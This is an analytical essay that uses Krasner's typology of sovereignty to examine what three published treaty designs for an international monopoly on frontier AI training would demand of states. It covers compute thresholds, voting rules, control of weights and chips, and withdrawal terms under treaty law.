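# Which Kinds of Sovereignty an International Monopoly on Frontier AI Would Take from States

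## What are the four kinds of sovereignty?

A frontier AI monopoly would be an international body with the sole right to train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or to decide who else may train them. No such body exists, but some proposals would create one by treaty and ban such training everywhere else. Critics say this would end national sovereignty. That claim is hard to assess because political scientists use "sovereignty" to mean at least four different things, and a state can lose one while keeping the others.

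Frontier AI systems are general-purpose models that can write text and software, analyse images or carry out tasks on a computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than a hundred independent experts, describes how developers build them. A developer passes very large amounts of data through a network of simple processing units, and when the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units. These strengths are called the model weights. After training, the weights are, for practical purposes, the model. They are a long list of numbers that anyone with enough suitable chips can copy and run, so a developer that publishes them cannot take them back.

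Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Engineers measure the computation used in training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (a five followed by 26 zeros), and that training computation for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. A training threshold is an amount of computation above which a treaty would forbid training or require a permit for it. If the growth continues, then two years after a threshold is set at the frontier, frontier models will take 25 times that much computation to train. A training threshold also does not count the extra computation a model does while people use it, which has produced a growing part of the improvement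 in these systems since early 2025.

### Recognition, autonomy, government and borders

Stephen Krasner, a political scientist at Stanford University, distinguished four meanings of sovereignty. Krasner (1999) argued in *Sovereignty* that states have never been as sovereign as people suppose. Krasner (2001) restated the four meanings more briefly in *Rethinking the sovereign state model* and renamed one of them.

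International legal sovereignty is other states' recognition of a territory as legally independent. A recognised state can make treaties, send ambassadors and join international organisations as a formal equal. On Krasner's account, this kind of sovereignty is compatible with any agreement the state enters without coercion. Even a government that signs away half its powers is exercising its international legal sovereignty when it signs.

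A state has Westphalian sovereignty when it excludes outside authority from its territory and institutions. A foreign power that chooses the state's ministers breaches this sovereignty, and so does an international court whose rulings bind its judges. An invitation from the government affects only whether anyone has a grievance. It doesn't prevent the breach, because an invited court has as much authority inside the country as an uninvited one.

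Domestic sovereignty, the oldest of the four meanings, is the structure of authority within a state and its ability to regulate what happens there. Jean Bodin and Thomas Hobbes, the classic theorists of sovereignty, were mainly concerned with it. Both wrote amid religious wars, and rioters nearly killed Bodin in Paris in 1572. Both theorists wanted a single authority that all subjects would accept, whatever their church. Later states have divided authority, through federations and parliaments for example, in ways neither theorist would have liked, but they have not become less orderly as a result.

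Interdependence sovereignty is a government's ability to control what crosses its borders, including goods, capital, people, information and disease. Writers on globalisation usually mean this kind when they say that sovereignty is eroding. They point out that a central bank struggles to run its own monetary policy when money moves freely, or that a censor struggles to control the internet. In these examples, the government cannot regulate effectively, though nobody disputes its right to regulate.

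### Authority and control

That last distinction, between authority and control, applies to all four kinds. Authority is a recognised right to decide, while control is the ability to bring about what one decides, including by force, with or without that right. Philpott (2001), in *Usurping the Sovereignty of Sovereignty?*, a long review of Krasner's book, gives the usual allocation: international legal and Westphalian sovereignty are matters of authority, interdependence sovereignty is a matter of control, and domestic sovereignty is both.

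Westphalian sovereignty is chiefly about who holds authority inside a state, but it can also be violated by an outsider who gives the orders there without legal authority. In a conference paper on the same book, the political scientist Robert Keohane calls it only "partly" about authority (Keohane (2010), in *Stephen Krasner*), and Krasner's 2001 essay defines it as the exclusion of outside authority in law and in fact. The Soviet Union, for example, had no legal title to run Poland but ran it anyway, and for a time a marshal of the Soviet army was Poland's minister of defence. Under a definition based only on legal rights, Poland would count as autonomous.

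Control and authority also affect each other over time. Keohane argues that power without authority is expensive and hard to maintain. He gives the example of Roman rule around the Black Sea in the first century BCE, where Rome's greed destroyed its legitimacy and opened the way to challengers. Krasner illustrates how a loss of interdependence sovereignty weakens the control half of domestic sovereignty with the example of a state that cannot stop drugs at the border and so will have trouble stopping their use at home.

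Governments and companies already talk about AI sovereignty in all four senses. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) sorted current policies by Krasner's kinds. They classed European schemes to keep data on servers inside the EU as interdependence sovereignty, and Indigenous nations' claim against Canada's federal government to own and control their data as domestic sovereignty. They classed an AI guide for small states, produced by Singapore and Rwanda, as international legal sovereignty. Their example of Westphalian sovereignty is South Korea, where efforts to build Korean models were spurred by OpenAI's GPT-4 answering that ownership of the Dokdo islands is disputed.

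That last case fits only loosely. A foreign chatbot may influence what Koreans believe, but it has no right to command anyone in Korea, and nobody obeys it as if it did. By Krasner's definitions, a state that relies on foreign technology loses some control but does not come under a foreign authority. The same distinction applies to much of what Yew and colleagues found companies selling as "sovereign" clouds, models and data centres. Companies sell these products as a source of capacity, and a state can lack capacity while keeping the legal right to make every decision on its territory.

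### Why "Vattelian"

Krasner found that the Peace of Westphalia, the two treaties of 1648 that ended the Thirty Years' War, largely permitted outside interference in rulers' internal affairs, despite its reputation for ending it. The Treaty of Osnabrück required Lutheran princes to let Catholic subjects worship at home, and Catholic princes to let Lutherans do the same. It also divided public offices between the two confessions in four German cities. France and Sweden guaranteed the terms, which gave both outside powers a continuing reason to interfere. Sweden held its new Baltic lands as fiefs of the Holy Roman Empire, a medieval arrangement. The princes' famous right to make alliances takes up one sentence in a treaty of 128 provisions, and they had already been making alliances for a century.

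In the later eighteenth century, the jurists Christian Wolff and Emmerich de Vattel introduced the idea that outsiders should keep out of a state's domestic affairs. Latin American states, then among the weaker states of the time, took it up in the nineteenth century. The United States did not formally accept it until the 1930s. This history explains the new label, "Vattelian sovereignty", for what the 1999 book had called Westphalian sovereignty.

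Scholars still disagree about whether the norm originated in 1648, but the dispute does not affect its content. Daniel Philpott's *Sovereignty*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defends the traditional date, arguing that states then became virtually the only form of constitutional authority in Europe and that wars of religious intervention became rare. This report uses "Westphalian" because it remains the more common term. Yew and colleagues use it, and Krasner himself had returned to "Westphalian/Vattelian" by 2013, in a comment on recognition posted by Harvard's Belfer Center.

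### How the kinds come apart

The four kinds of sovereignty are worth separating because they don't always rise and fall together. Krasner calls sovereignty "a basket of goods" and uses cases to show that its parts need not go together.

Somalia in the late 1990s had no government able to police its borders, so it had almost no interdependence sovereignty. By definition, it could still have Westphalian sovereignty as long as no outsider tried to shape its domestic institutions. Zaire, which became the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1997, had an ineffective government for much of the decade but kept its international recognition throughout.

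The states of Eastern Europe during the Cold War were the reverse of Somalia. They had functioning governments and diplomatic recognition, but they lacked autonomy. The Soviet Union dictated their domestic institutions and policies, and their armies answered to communist parties that the Soviet party had penetrated.

The members of the European Union gave up autonomy too, but by consent. They used their international legal sovereignty, the power to make treaties, to set up a court above their own courts and to accept votes they might lose. In the 2013 comment at the Belfer Center, Krasner notes that the members also keep separate seats in the World Trade Organization, even though they cannot act separately there. No other state has questioned their recognition over this, and he thinks that is because none had an interest in doing so.

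A territory can also govern itself and deal with the outside world without wide recognition. When Krasner wrote that comment, no state recognised Somaliland, the breakaway north of Somalia, yet it governed itself well enough to run an HIV programme with foreign support that the rest of Somalia did not have. About twenty UN members recognised the government of Taiwan, which had an income per head above $20,000 and American military assistance. A treaty that left a state's recognition untouched would therefore preserve something of real but limited value. The comment lists the benefits of recognition as easier contracting, some prestige, better access to aid, and a striking record of safety from conquest.

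### Four ways to compromise sovereignty

The European and East European cases both ended with outside authority inside the state, but most people would judge them very differently. Krasner distinguishes such cases by asking whether the arrangement leaves anyone worse off than before and whether each party's conduct depends on what the other does.

| | Conduct depends on the other party | Conduct does not depend on it |
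|---|---|---|
| Nobody is worse off | Contract | Convention |
| Somebody is worse off | Coercion | Imposition |

Human rights accords are the standard example of conventions. A government promises to treat its own people in a certain way, and it has no reason to break that promise if a neighbour breaks the same one. Some conventions change how governments act. Rulings under the European Convention on Human Rights, in force since 1953, changed detention practices in Belgium and Germany and trial procedure in Sweden. Others have almost no consequences for the signatory, which may be why the Soviet Union had ratified 14 of the 22 United Nations human rights instruments by 1987 and the United States six.

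In a contract, each side performs because the other does, and would stop if the other stopped. Most of Krasner's examples involve loans to weak governments, from the foreign commission that took over Greek revenues after 1897 to the conditions set by the International Monetary Fund. An arms control agreement would work the same way. A contract breaches Westphalian sovereignty when it gives outsiders a say over domestic institutions or personnel, or sets up an authority that reaches across borders. Many contracts do neither, including those that change only a state's foreign policy and those that change a domestic policy with no other consequence. On this reading, a promise not to train large AI models would not by itself be a breach, but one that came with a foreign inspectorate able to give orders might well be.

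Coercion begins when the stronger party removes the option of leaving things as they were, though the target can still refuse its demands. Economic sanctions are the usual example, since a government under sanctions must either change its policy or suffer for keeping it. Imposition is the extreme, where refusal would mean the end of the state or of its rulers. In 1832 Britain, France and Russia gave Greece a monarchy and chose the under-age second son of the King of Bavaria as its king, and the Greeks had nothing to bargain with. Coercion and imposition differ in degree, depending on how much the target would suffer by refusing.

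A state's signature is thus poor evidence that it agreed by contract rather than under coercion. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber has described "go it alone" power, by which strong states change the situation so that a weaker one does better to join than to stay out, though it would have preferred no change. Krasner classes this as coercion. Whether a treaty counts as a contract can depend, however, on the baseline used to judge it. Krasner calls the Peace of Westphalia a contract because the Habsburg emperor preferred religious toleration in Germany to more fighting, which makes a ruinous war the baseline. Compared with the years before the war, the emperor lost. Anyone who applies the test to a new treaty also has to choose a baseline.

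Krasner says that coercing an established state violates international legal sovereignty, since agreements should be voluntary. He also says that Poland had international legal sovereignty under Soviet domination. Both can be true if the term covers both the status of being recognized as a state and the rule that agreements should be voluntary. The Soviet Union broke the rule, but Poland kept the status, including its embassies and its seat at the United Nations.

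### Organised hypocrisy

Krasner calls a world in which rulers keep professing these principles and keep breaking them "organized hypocrisy", a phrase he took from Nils Brunsson's work on local politics in Sweden. The norms of sovereignty are old and well known, but they conflict with other norms, such as human rights, and no authority above states decides which should prevail. Rulers answer mainly to people at home, and when a principle conflicts with an interest, they usually follow the interest. In the 1999 book, Krasner found that leaders have mostly honoured international legal sovereignty but have treated Westphalian sovereignty as far more provisional.

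Philpott objects that the book collects violations of sovereignty without counting the occasions when states left each other alone. Some 190 states run their own schools, taxes, police and much else year after year without interference, so a fair count might show that states respect sovereignty far more often than they violate it. In the essay, Krasner concedes that he found his cases of lending and minority rights by searching for violations, and he offers the great peace settlements as a fairer sample. Every settlement he examines, from Westphalia to the Dayton Accords on Bosnia, contains some breach of autonomy. These settlements are better evidence, but victors are especially likely to rearrange other countries' governments when they make peace. Philpott therefore has the stronger case on how often sovereignty is violated. His objection doesn't undermine the narrower finding that many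 states have let outside authority in, or had it forced on them, and that other states went on treating them as states.

Philpott's deeper objection is that rules can matter even when players break them. People foul constantly in pick-up basketball, but without the rules there would be no fouls and no game. The norm of sovereignty likewise defines who the players are in world politics, which may be why rulers keep returning to a principle they often violate.

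### Is a loss of control a loss of sovereignty?

Many scholars would strike interdependence sovereignty from the list because it involves, in Philpott's words, "mere power, not constitutional authority". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defines sovereignty as "supreme authority within a territory", and authority as a right to command and be obeyed, as distinct from the ability to make people do things. A government that cannot keep capital or software from crossing its border is weaker than it was, but it still has the right to legislate on both, and no one else has acquired that right. If weakness reduced sovereignty, a small poor country would by definition be less sovereign than a large rich one, and the legal equality of states would make no sense. Krasner's own description supports this objection, since he says that interdependence sovereignty is purely a matter of control.

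The political theorist Alan James equates sovereignty with constitutional independence, which a state either has or does not, so on his view no treaty could take away only part of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on sovereignty, authority must be supreme where it exists, but its scope can be limited, so members of the European Union are sovereign over defence but not over trade policy. This second view seems more useful for a treaty on a single technology, because it allows a state to give up authority over AI training and nothing else.

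One reply is that people do use "sovereignty" to mean control, and labeling that use separately does less harm than ignoring it. Philpott partly agrees, since he denies that interdependence sovereignty is a kind of sovereignty but still calls the typology an advance because other writers had conflated the meanings. I think a better reply, which belongs to historians as much as to lawyers, starts from domestic sovereignty.

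Bodin and Hobbes wanted an authority that could end a civil war, which a right to command could not do if nobody obeyed it. Accordingly, Michael Ross Fowler and Julie Marie Bunck, whose 1995 book Philpott reviews alongside Krasner's, list supremacy in fact among the traditional marks of a sovereign state. In his 2013 comment at the Belfer Center, Krasner names only three attributes of sovereignty, but he still includes effective control and treats control over borders as part of domestic sovereignty.

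If the objectors are nevertheless right, recognition, the exclusion of outside authority and the constitutional half of domestic sovereignty remain questions of sovereignty, while borders, chips and enforcement become questions of power. A government that cannot keep a banned model's weights out of the country is in the same position whichever term is used. But a government can protest against a breach of its rights even when the breach does it no harm, whereas it has to weigh a loss of power against whatever the treaty gives in return.

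## What would a frontier AI monopoly demand of states?

The demands would depend on the treaty, and three published designs are detailed enough to compare. The earliest, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), describes a worldwide moratorium on developing advanced AI that exempts only a single international laboratory.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, goes further towards a legal text. It ends with a plain-English treaty for a US-led consortium called "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. Forethought defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task people do, more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

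The third design would halt development instead of pooling it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the fifteen articles of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers expect catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. The paper defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty is relevant to a monopoly because banning training outside one requires much the same enforcement as banning it everywhere, and the other two designs leave most of that enforcement vague.

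All three proposals come from private researchers who are not firmly committed to them. Hausenloy and colleagues set political feasibility aside, and Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of the work as a line of research Forethought does not plan to pursue. In a footnote to the newsletter edition of Forethought's treaty note, *An international project to develop AGI*, the author reports becoming more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to keep AI systems doing what their developers intend.

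### Who may train, and above what size

Under MAGIC, only the consortium could train models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Its staff would begin with systems at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, look for safer and more interpretable ways to build them, and move on to more capable systems only after proving the earlier ones safe. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a set of recommendations addressed to the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, keeps the 10²⁴ FLOP limit and adds a lower "danger threshold". Between the two, a company could train a model only after convincing a regulator certified by MAGIC that the risk was acceptably low.

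Intelsat for AGI proposes an organisation that would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop its models. Training above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the organisation would be banned, except that a member could train a larger model at home if the organisation approved and could verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research to a meaningful degree. The organisation would therefore both develop frontier AI and license others to develop it.

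MIRI's draft sets three thresholds for training. It bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP everywhere, with exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site. Further training of existing models has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. Many of those models are free to download, so nobody can stop people from running them, but a treaty could still stop large modifications.

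Whether the ban's threshold is 10²⁴ or 10²⁷ operations changes which countries it would affect. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, a type of AI chip made by Nvidia, could perform 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. Reaching 10²⁷ would take them two thousand years. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares such a cluster to one that a well-funded university laboratory might own.

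The counts of existing models support the same conclusion. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. None was known to have passed Forethought's threshold of 10²⁷, since Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest known model, used only half that. At fivefold growth a year, however, the frontier would cross that threshold within about five months of Grok 4. A limit of 10²⁴ would also stop a government from training a mid-sized model in its own language, even if it had no ambition to reach the frontier.

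### Who decides

Hausenloy and colleagues promise "collective" governance but give no voting rule, so a government could not tell from their paper how much influence it would have. Under Miotti's proposal, MAGIC itself would set and update the thresholds, and the signatories would meet at least once a year to discuss them.

Under MIRI's proposed treaty, an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would act only by consensus. Either country could also veto any decision of the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the treaty from day to day. Other parties could recommend amendments and attend the council's discussions when invited, but an amendment would need only the council members' agreement to take effect. Scher and colleagues leave open for negotiation whether other powerful states would join the council.

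The nine founders in Forethought's proposal are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which Forethought chose for their place in the chip supply chain. Votes are proportional to equity. The US holds 52%, and the other eight founders hold 15% between them. Another 10% goes to countries in good standing, which outsiders earn by obeying the training ban. The remaining 23% is for sale in stages to governments or companies that join later.

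The US holds 52% of the vote, so it can pass ordinary decisions alone, since they need only a simple majority. Major decisions need two-thirds, so the US can block any of them but needs another 14.7 percentage points to pass one. The eight other founders hold 15% combined. If they were the only US allies and held equal stakes, a single refusal among them would defeat the proposal.

That check depends on which shares count towards the total. Companies may own equity but may not vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and their shares were excluded from the total, the US would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, and would have a two-thirds majority alone. The same is true whenever at least 22 points of equity are excluded, since 52/78 is exactly two-thirds. Unsold shares raise the same problem. Nobody will have bought any of the 23% when the organisation opens, so the US could start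 with a two-thirds majority unless the unsold votes counted as abstentions.

It is also unclear whether the 10% held by countries in good standing would carry votes. Forethought ties votes to equity, but its treaty text lists influence over decisions among the benefits reserved for members.

| Equity that carries votes | Total votes | US share |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52.0% |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% |
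| All except the 23% for sale | 77 | 67.5% |
| Only the founders' equity | 67 | 77.6% |

Forethought's summary includes a second condition that would fix this. A major decision also needs the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. Even if all the Five Eyes countries agreed, they would need at least one of the four chip-supply states, and those four could together block any major decision.

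The treaty text in the appendix leaves out the founders' condition and requires only two-thirds of the vote share for major decisions. This looks like an oversight, because Forethought's stated reason for the stricter rule is to put meaningful constraints on US power. If governments signed the appendix as written, the US, with 67.5% of the votes, could make major decisions alone, including amending the treaty, enforcing it, choosing the company that builds AGI and ruling on whether an outsider is in good standing.

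The training threshold is not on that list. The appendix lets the organisation change it, so on a plain reading the US could raise or lower it by an ordinary majority, whichever version of the rule for major decisions applied. This fits the design's aim of giving other countries real influence over a few decisions and letting the US run the rest.

### Who holds the weights and the chips

MAGIC would keep its models in one of the world's most secure facilities, cut off from outside networks. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral host such as Singapore, and acknowledge that a network of fewer than ten laboratories might do better research but be less secure. Member governments would not necessarily see the work, and even researchers from signatory countries would receive results only after vetting.

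Forethought proposes putting half of the project's computing power in the US and half in other founding countries, to guard against the US taking everything for itself. The leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches for the data centres, though Forethought does not specify whether one leader could act alone. It concedes in the newsletter edition that the US might refuse this. A milder version would give each founding state a fraction of the chips, which it could destroy at any time if it thought others were breaking the agreement.

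The model weights would be encrypted, and each of the nine founders would hold a part of the key, so that decrypting the weights takes six of them. Forethought suggests Shamir's secret sharing, a standard method in cryptography. The key is the value at zero of a random polynomial of degree five, and each founder gets one other point on the curve. Any six points determine the polynomial and so reveal the key, while five reveal nothing about it. This protects the weights in storage, but to run the model, the project would ordinarily have to decrypt them on working chips. The country where those chips are located could then try to seize them, which the kill switches are meant to prevent.

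Under MIRI's draft, the present owners of weights and chips would keep them but lose much of their freedom to use them. Each party would have 120 days to declare to the Coalition Technical Body every facility holding a cluster larger than sixteen H100s, or the equivalent, so that inspectors could check how the chips are being used. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely. The technical body would have to approve each transfer of AI chips and would track new ones from the factory onwards. Any plant it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

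### What outsiders receive, and when the arrangement ends

MAGIC would share its benefits only with signatories. They would first receive scientific results like those of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. The economic gains from general-purpose systems would follow if the consortium judged those systems safe. States that stayed out would face export controls on AI chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment. Miotti adds diplomatic pressure, including sanctions.

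Forethought tries to make staying out tolerable. A non-member keeps its good standing if it has verifiably not attempted an unapproved training run above 10²⁷ FLOP and has not made cyberattacks or taken "other aggressive action" against members. In return it gets part of the 10% of equity, half of which the organisation divides equally among countries and half by population. It can pay to use the organisation's released models remotely and can trade in products made with AI. It also receives promises that nobody will use the technology to violate its sovereignty and that it will get a fair share of newly valuable resources. Only members may buy frontier chips, meaning H100s or better. Countries that lose their good standing lose all AI-related trade.

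Under MIRI's draft, parties would normally refuse to sell non-parties AI chips or the machines that make them. Non-parties could still rent chips located in a party's territory, where inspectors would monitor the chips. The draft also authorises sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on facilities, whether or not the state concerned has signed.

The designs also differ in how long they last. MAGIC has no end date. Forethought calls its treaty an interim arrangement and requires a definitive one within five years of the development of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. The treaty has no rule for what happens if the members cannot agree on a successor by then. MIRI's treaty has no end date, but members can withdraw on a year's notice. MIRI expects that the halt might need to last for decades. One of the conditions it suggests for lifting the halt is the creation of a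 globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution, so the halt could turn into something close to MAGIC.

### Demands that come with any monopoly

Four demands appear in all three designs, and each would be hard to remove without giving up the monopoly.

1. A state gives up the right to decide alone whether a training run above the threshold may go ahead on its territory. It also has to put the ban into its own law, since private companies do most of the training.

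2. It lets an international body move the threshold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years, and a fixed limit would no longer exclude it. A treaty that needed fresh consent from every party for each change would probably fall behind.

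3. It shows others that it is complying. MAGIC would begin with the records that cloud-computing companies already keep, while MIRI's inspectors would work inside the data centres. Some access of this kind is unavoidable, because each government will suspect the others of hiding chips.

4. It helps to keep the means of training away from states that reject the ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if the US and China paused without enforcing the ban on others, the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years.

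The fourth demand also appears in proposals without a monopoly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes that companies keep training frontier models under national regulators, but it too would withhold the most advanced chips from states that reject international safeguards. A government that objects to chip controls therefore objects to a much wider range of proposals than these three.

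The remaining demands vary with the design. Only Forethought's founders have to invest in proportion to their equity. Their investments could be very large, since Forethought expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade if trends continue. Only MIRI's parties have to ban whole areas of AI research, whereas MAGIC's secrecy rules apply to its own scientists. Miotti's version of MAGIC extends beyond training, with an emergency system that would let regulators withdraw a model people are already using.

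The designs also differ on whether rival powers would have to work together. MIRI puts the US and China jointly in charge, and Hausenloy and colleagues hope both would champion MAGIC. Forethought would invite China to join later as an ordinary member. Belfield, who proposes a US-led partnership of allies, thinks a joint US-China project is neither feasible nor desirable.

### The same terms for three states

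Under Intelsat for AGI, the United States would be the dominant member, hosting half the computing power and winning every ordinary vote. It would also have to stop its companies from training the largest models without approval, and accept foreign-controlled switches that could shut down data centres on its soil. MIRI's draft would give the United States and China equal standing, with each able to block the other, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this gives up the American lead in AI.

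The Netherlands is one of the smaller founders, but the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Forethought does not say how the eight smaller founders would divide their 15% of the equity. An equal split would give the Dutch just under 2% and require them to contribute about $20 billion to a trillion-dollar project. Their vote would matter much more under the founders' condition, which lets any four founders block a major decision, than under the appendix, where it might have no effect.

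The Netherlands would have most of its leverage before signing. Forethought lists a refusal to supply lithography machines among the threats that could get the US to negotiate, but it also expects the US to join in order to secure that supply. Under MIRI's draft, the Netherlands would be an ordinary party with no seat on the initial council, and ASML would need consent from both the US and China for each sale of a machine for making AI chips to a customer in another member country.

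Suppose India, for example, declined to join Intelsat for AGI but obeyed the ban and stayed in good standing. It could train its own models up to 10²⁷ FLOP if it could find the chips, but it would have no right to buy H100s or anything better. It has a little over a sixth of the world's people, so its portion of the 10% would be roughly 1% of the equity if nearly every country took part. India would have no reserved seat on the board, because Forethought reserves seats for countries with more than 1% of the investment and India would have invested nothing.

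The organisation would determine India's good standing by a major decision. Under the founders' condition, at least six governments would have to agree before India lost its place in AI-related trade. Under the appendix's wording, the US government could decide alone if non-voting shareholders held enough of the equity. The other two treaties have no such intermediate status. India would face export controls on AI chips if it refused to sign MAGIC, and would need the technical body's authorisation to import even ordinary modern processors if it refused to sign MIRI's treaty.

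## Would member states stay legally independent and equal?

Under all three designs, members would keep their embassies, their seats at the United Nations and the power to make other treaties, so their international legal sovereignty, or recognition as legally independent states, looks safe. Lawyers have often argued over the past century that a government exercises its sovereignty, rather than giving any up, when it signs a binding treaty. How well this argument applies to an AI monopoly depends on whether members can leave, whether anyone forces outsiders to join, and how unequal the members are.

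### The Wimbledon principle

On 21 March 1921, Germany refused to let the *Wimbledon* pass through its Kiel Canal, which links the North Sea to the Baltic. A French company had chartered the English steamship to carry 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores to the Polish naval base at Danzig. Germany was neutral in the war between Poland and Russia and had banned the transit of arms to either side. But the Treaty of Versailles required it to keep the canal open to ships of every nation it was at peace with. The *Wimbledon* waited eleven days, then sailed through the Danish straits instead. Britain, France, Italy and Japan took Germany to court over the refusal.

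In the *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923), Germany argued that a neutral's right to stop arms shipments was an essential part of its sovereignty, which it could not sign away in advance. The Permanent Court of International Justice rejected this argument. It agreed that a promise to do something, or to refrain from it, restricts how a state may use its sovereign rights, but denied that such a promise abandons sovereignty, because "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". The Kiel Canal was still German, but Germany had to run it in a certain way.

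Krasner's definition of international legal sovereignty leads to the same result, provided nobody coerced the state into signing. A state that promises never to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP has agreed to refrain from a particular act, and on this view it is as sovereign as before.

The judges did give states one protection by saying that a court should read an unclear clause limiting sovereignty narrowly, though never against its plain words. A government could use that rule in a dispute over whether some new way of improving old models counts as training. It would have less room to argue under MIRI's draft, in which Scher and colleagues presume that any unauthorised development beyond the treaty's training limits aims at superintelligence.

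The *Wimbledon* is an odd precedent for free consent, because Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 after losing a war and under an Allied threat to resume fighting. The law of the time accepted treaties that victors imposed by force, so the judges could treat the signature as an exercise of sovereignty without asking whether Germany had a choice. Krasner's condition about coercion would rule out this example.

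The Treaty of Versailles also specified exactly what Germany had to allow. Obligations under an AI treaty would be more open-ended, because the body that runs it has to be able to change the training threshold. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 treaty that sets the rules for other treaties, the parties amend a treaty by agreement among themselves unless its text provides otherwise. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China could instead amend the treaty for everyone, and the head of its technical body could change a threshold immediately, for up to thirty days, if waiting would create a security risk.

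In law, the other parties would have consented to all of this in advance. States accepted something similar in the UN Charter, under which an amendment binds every member once two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, have ratified it. But smaller UN members can vote on Charter amendments, while a smaller party that disliked an amendment under MIRI's draft could only recommend a different one or leave.

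### What a right to leave is worth

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how a treaty that caps AI training might end, and quotes three articles of the Vienna Convention on the subject, including Articles 54 and 56. Under Article 54, a party can leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. Under Article 56, a party can't leave a treaty that has no clause on ending or leaving unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so.

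Under Article 62, a party can rely on a fundamental change of circumstances only if nobody foresaw the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent, and the change radically transforms the party's remaining obligations.

Finke thinks one likely case for invoking Article 62 is when an outsider gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories. I doubt that a court would agree, because the negotiators of such a treaty would foresee that danger. MIRI's draft has whole articles on export controls and sabotage because of it. The duty not to train would also stay the same, however burdensome it became. In 1997 the International Court of Justice refused to let Hungary use the same doctrine to escape a treaty on building dams on the Danube.

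A state that wants to be free to leave should therefore insist on a withdrawal clause, above all if the treaty has an end date, as Intelsat for AGI does. Article 56 applies only to treaties that have no provision on termination, so its wording does not cover a treaty with an end date and no withdrawal clause. A party that wanted to leave such a treaty early would need the consent of all the other parties.

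Finke compared the exit terms of eight earlier agreements, including arms control treaties and the Paris Agreement on climate change. None sets conditions under which the whole treaty ends because it has achieved its purpose. Most instead cover withdrawal by a single state, and several allow it if "extraordinary events" have put that state's supreme interests at risk. The notice period is three months in the Biological Weapons Convention and two years in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

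For AI, Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the cap, subject to the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A state could also withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it.

The four-month notice period comes from a scenario in which an outsider that had been far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. Signatories need to be free of the treaty before the outsider is ready. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is twelve months, but one developer has finished a frontier facility in about four, so Finke uses the lower figure. Roughly seven in ten of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had a longer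 notice period.

Finke assumes that the signatories cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth in computing power. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI. Finke also assumes that a state can start training soon after its notice period ends. This is realistic for a country with its own data centres and engineers, and no signatory in the scenario has given those up.

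A member of a monopoly might have given up both. A country that left MAGIC would take neither the weights nor the chips with it. A founder that left Intelsat for AGI could no longer buy frontier chips. It would also be further behind than when it joined. If training computation inside the monopoly kept growing fivefold a year, frontier runs after three years would be 125 times as large as those the member gave up when it joined.

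MIRI's draft goes further. Its withdrawal clause opens with the traditional phrase about a state "exercising its national sovereignty", then requires twelve months' notice. During those months, the departing state must hand over or permanently disable every chip cluster above the treaty's size limit, along with its advanced chip-making equipment. After leaving, it could still face sabotage or military strikes if it seems to be working towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms are stricter than any they could readily find in earlier treaties. They want leaving to be hard because one departure could restart the race.

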